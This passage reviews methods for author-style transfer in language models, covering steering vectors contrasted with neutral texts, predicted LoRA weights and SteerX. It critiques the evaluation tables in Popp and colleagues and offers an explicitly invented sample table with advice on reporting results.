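If the author writes about robots in short sentences and the others write about medicine in long ones, the vector pushes towards both short sentences and robots. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, avoid this by contrasting each of the author's texts with a neutral text about the same thing:

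author's text − neutral text = (c + s_author) − (c + s_neutral) = s_author − s_neutral

The content cancels only if the neutral text covers the same material as the example. Popp and colleagues used abstracts of machine-learning papers and had Qwen3-4B write each neutral abstract from an outline of the same paper. Any content missing from the outline could therefore remain in the vector.

Their task was to turn the outline of a new paper into an abstract in its author's style, given three of the author's earlier abstracts. They also trained one network to predict a steering vector from the three abstracts, and another to predict LoRA weights. In the table, "style" is the percentage of abstracts that a classifier matched to the right author. "Preferred" is how often an LLM judge preferred the output to the author's real abstract, and "on topic" is how often the judge decided that the output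 described the right paper. The classifier also picks up subject matter, and it matched 31.0% of abstracts written with no author information but only 53.2% of the real ones. Its scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking methods.

| Method | Style, 203 authors seen in training | Preferred | On topic | Style, 328 new authors | Preferred | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 22.9 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
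| Examples in the prompt | 28.1 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 38.1 | 95.6 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 97.0 |
| Steering, neutral contrast | 34.5 | 94.3 | 97.5 | 26.2 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Steering, predicted vector | 35.0 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 28.4 | 87.5 | 99.4 |
| Predicted LoRA weights | 36.5 | 91.3 | 97.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2 | – | 97.0 | 41.5 | – | 100.0 |

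Fine-tuning improves style the most, but its abstracts often repeat themselves and the judge usually prefers the real ones. Steering with the neutral contrast scores only 3.5 points higher than using no author information, a difference of 7 abstracts out of 203. On validation data, the neutral contrast scored 36.0% and the contrast with other authors 34.0%, a difference of about four abstracts. The argument for the neutral contrast is sound, but these scores are a weak test of it. Each test paper is by the target author, so leaked subject matter would often fit the paper and could help the classifier.

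The content column is also a weak test. Popp and colleagues checked the judge by pairing abstracts with unrelated introductions, and it detected these mismatches almost perfectly. An abstract that described the right paper but reported the wrong result could still pass.

The preference rate can fall because the writing gets worse or because it gets closer to the author's style. The model's default prose scores 97.9%, while an output identical to the author's abstract would score about 50%, because the judge sees each pair in both orders. A fall from 97.9% to 94.3% could therefore have either cause. Fine-tuning scores 38.1%, which is lower than perfect imitation would score and so indicates damage.

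Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their learned methods capture individual authors or just shift the text towards human writing in general. Comparing the vectors' directions helps little, because the predicted and neutral-contrast vectors were almost at right angles, yet their style scores differed by one abstract. Steering with another author's examples would be a more useful check, because a vector specific to the target author should then lose its advantage.

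Some methods of filtering the examples keep their subject matter. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a vector built from everything a user has written includes material unrelated to their preferences, such as stock connecting phrases. It keeps only the words that become much more probable when the model also sees the user's other texts, then has a model turn them into a description for steering. For someone who mostly reviews films about dogs, "dog" would probably pass this filter. This suits SteerX's task of predicting what a user would write, but it would be a fault when rewriting someone else's text.

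### A sample table

The table below uses invented scores for a rewriting task. Style is a Towards score, and coherence and content are scored from 0 to 2. Overlap is the share of the output's three-word sequences that occur in the examples but not in the source. This measure avoids ROUGE's bias towards short outputs.

| Method and setting | Style | Coherence | Content | Overlap | Median length ratio |
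|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 0.55 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Examples, copied whole | 1.00 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Prompt with the examples | 0.78 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 35% | 2.6 |
| Prompt with a description of the style | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2% | 1.3 |
| Steering, strength 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2% | 1.1 |
| Steering, strength 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.7 |
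| Steering, search per input (0.35 to 0.65, median 0.50) | 0.70 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2% | 1.1 |
| Steering, strength 0.5, another author's examples | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1% | 1.1 |

The first two rows are baselines, one with no style transfer and one with only copying. Prompting with the examples gives the best style score of the real methods, but more than a third of the phrases in its output come from the examples. Steering at a strength of 0.5 raises the style score by 0.13 over the source. Steering with another author's examples raises it by 0.06, so only about half of the gain is specific to the target author. The search row gives the range of strengths chosen because readers can't reproduce the result from the average alone.

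When the author's texts are much shorter or longer than the source, the report should also list their average length under the table, because length can be part of a style. Readers can then judge whether a length ratio of 0.7 reflects lost content or the author's brevity.

The caption should state how many examples the method used, how the evaluator chose them, and which text each overlap score refers to. For example, Zhao and colleagues calculate ROUGE against the text the user actually wrote, so higher is better, while Tran and colleagues calculate it against the example, so lower is better. The choice of examples can greatly affect the results. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well language models imitate everyday authors, gave the model five emails by the target author. When these were on the same topic as the test email, the top-five accuracy of authorship attribution fell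 from 69% to 36%.
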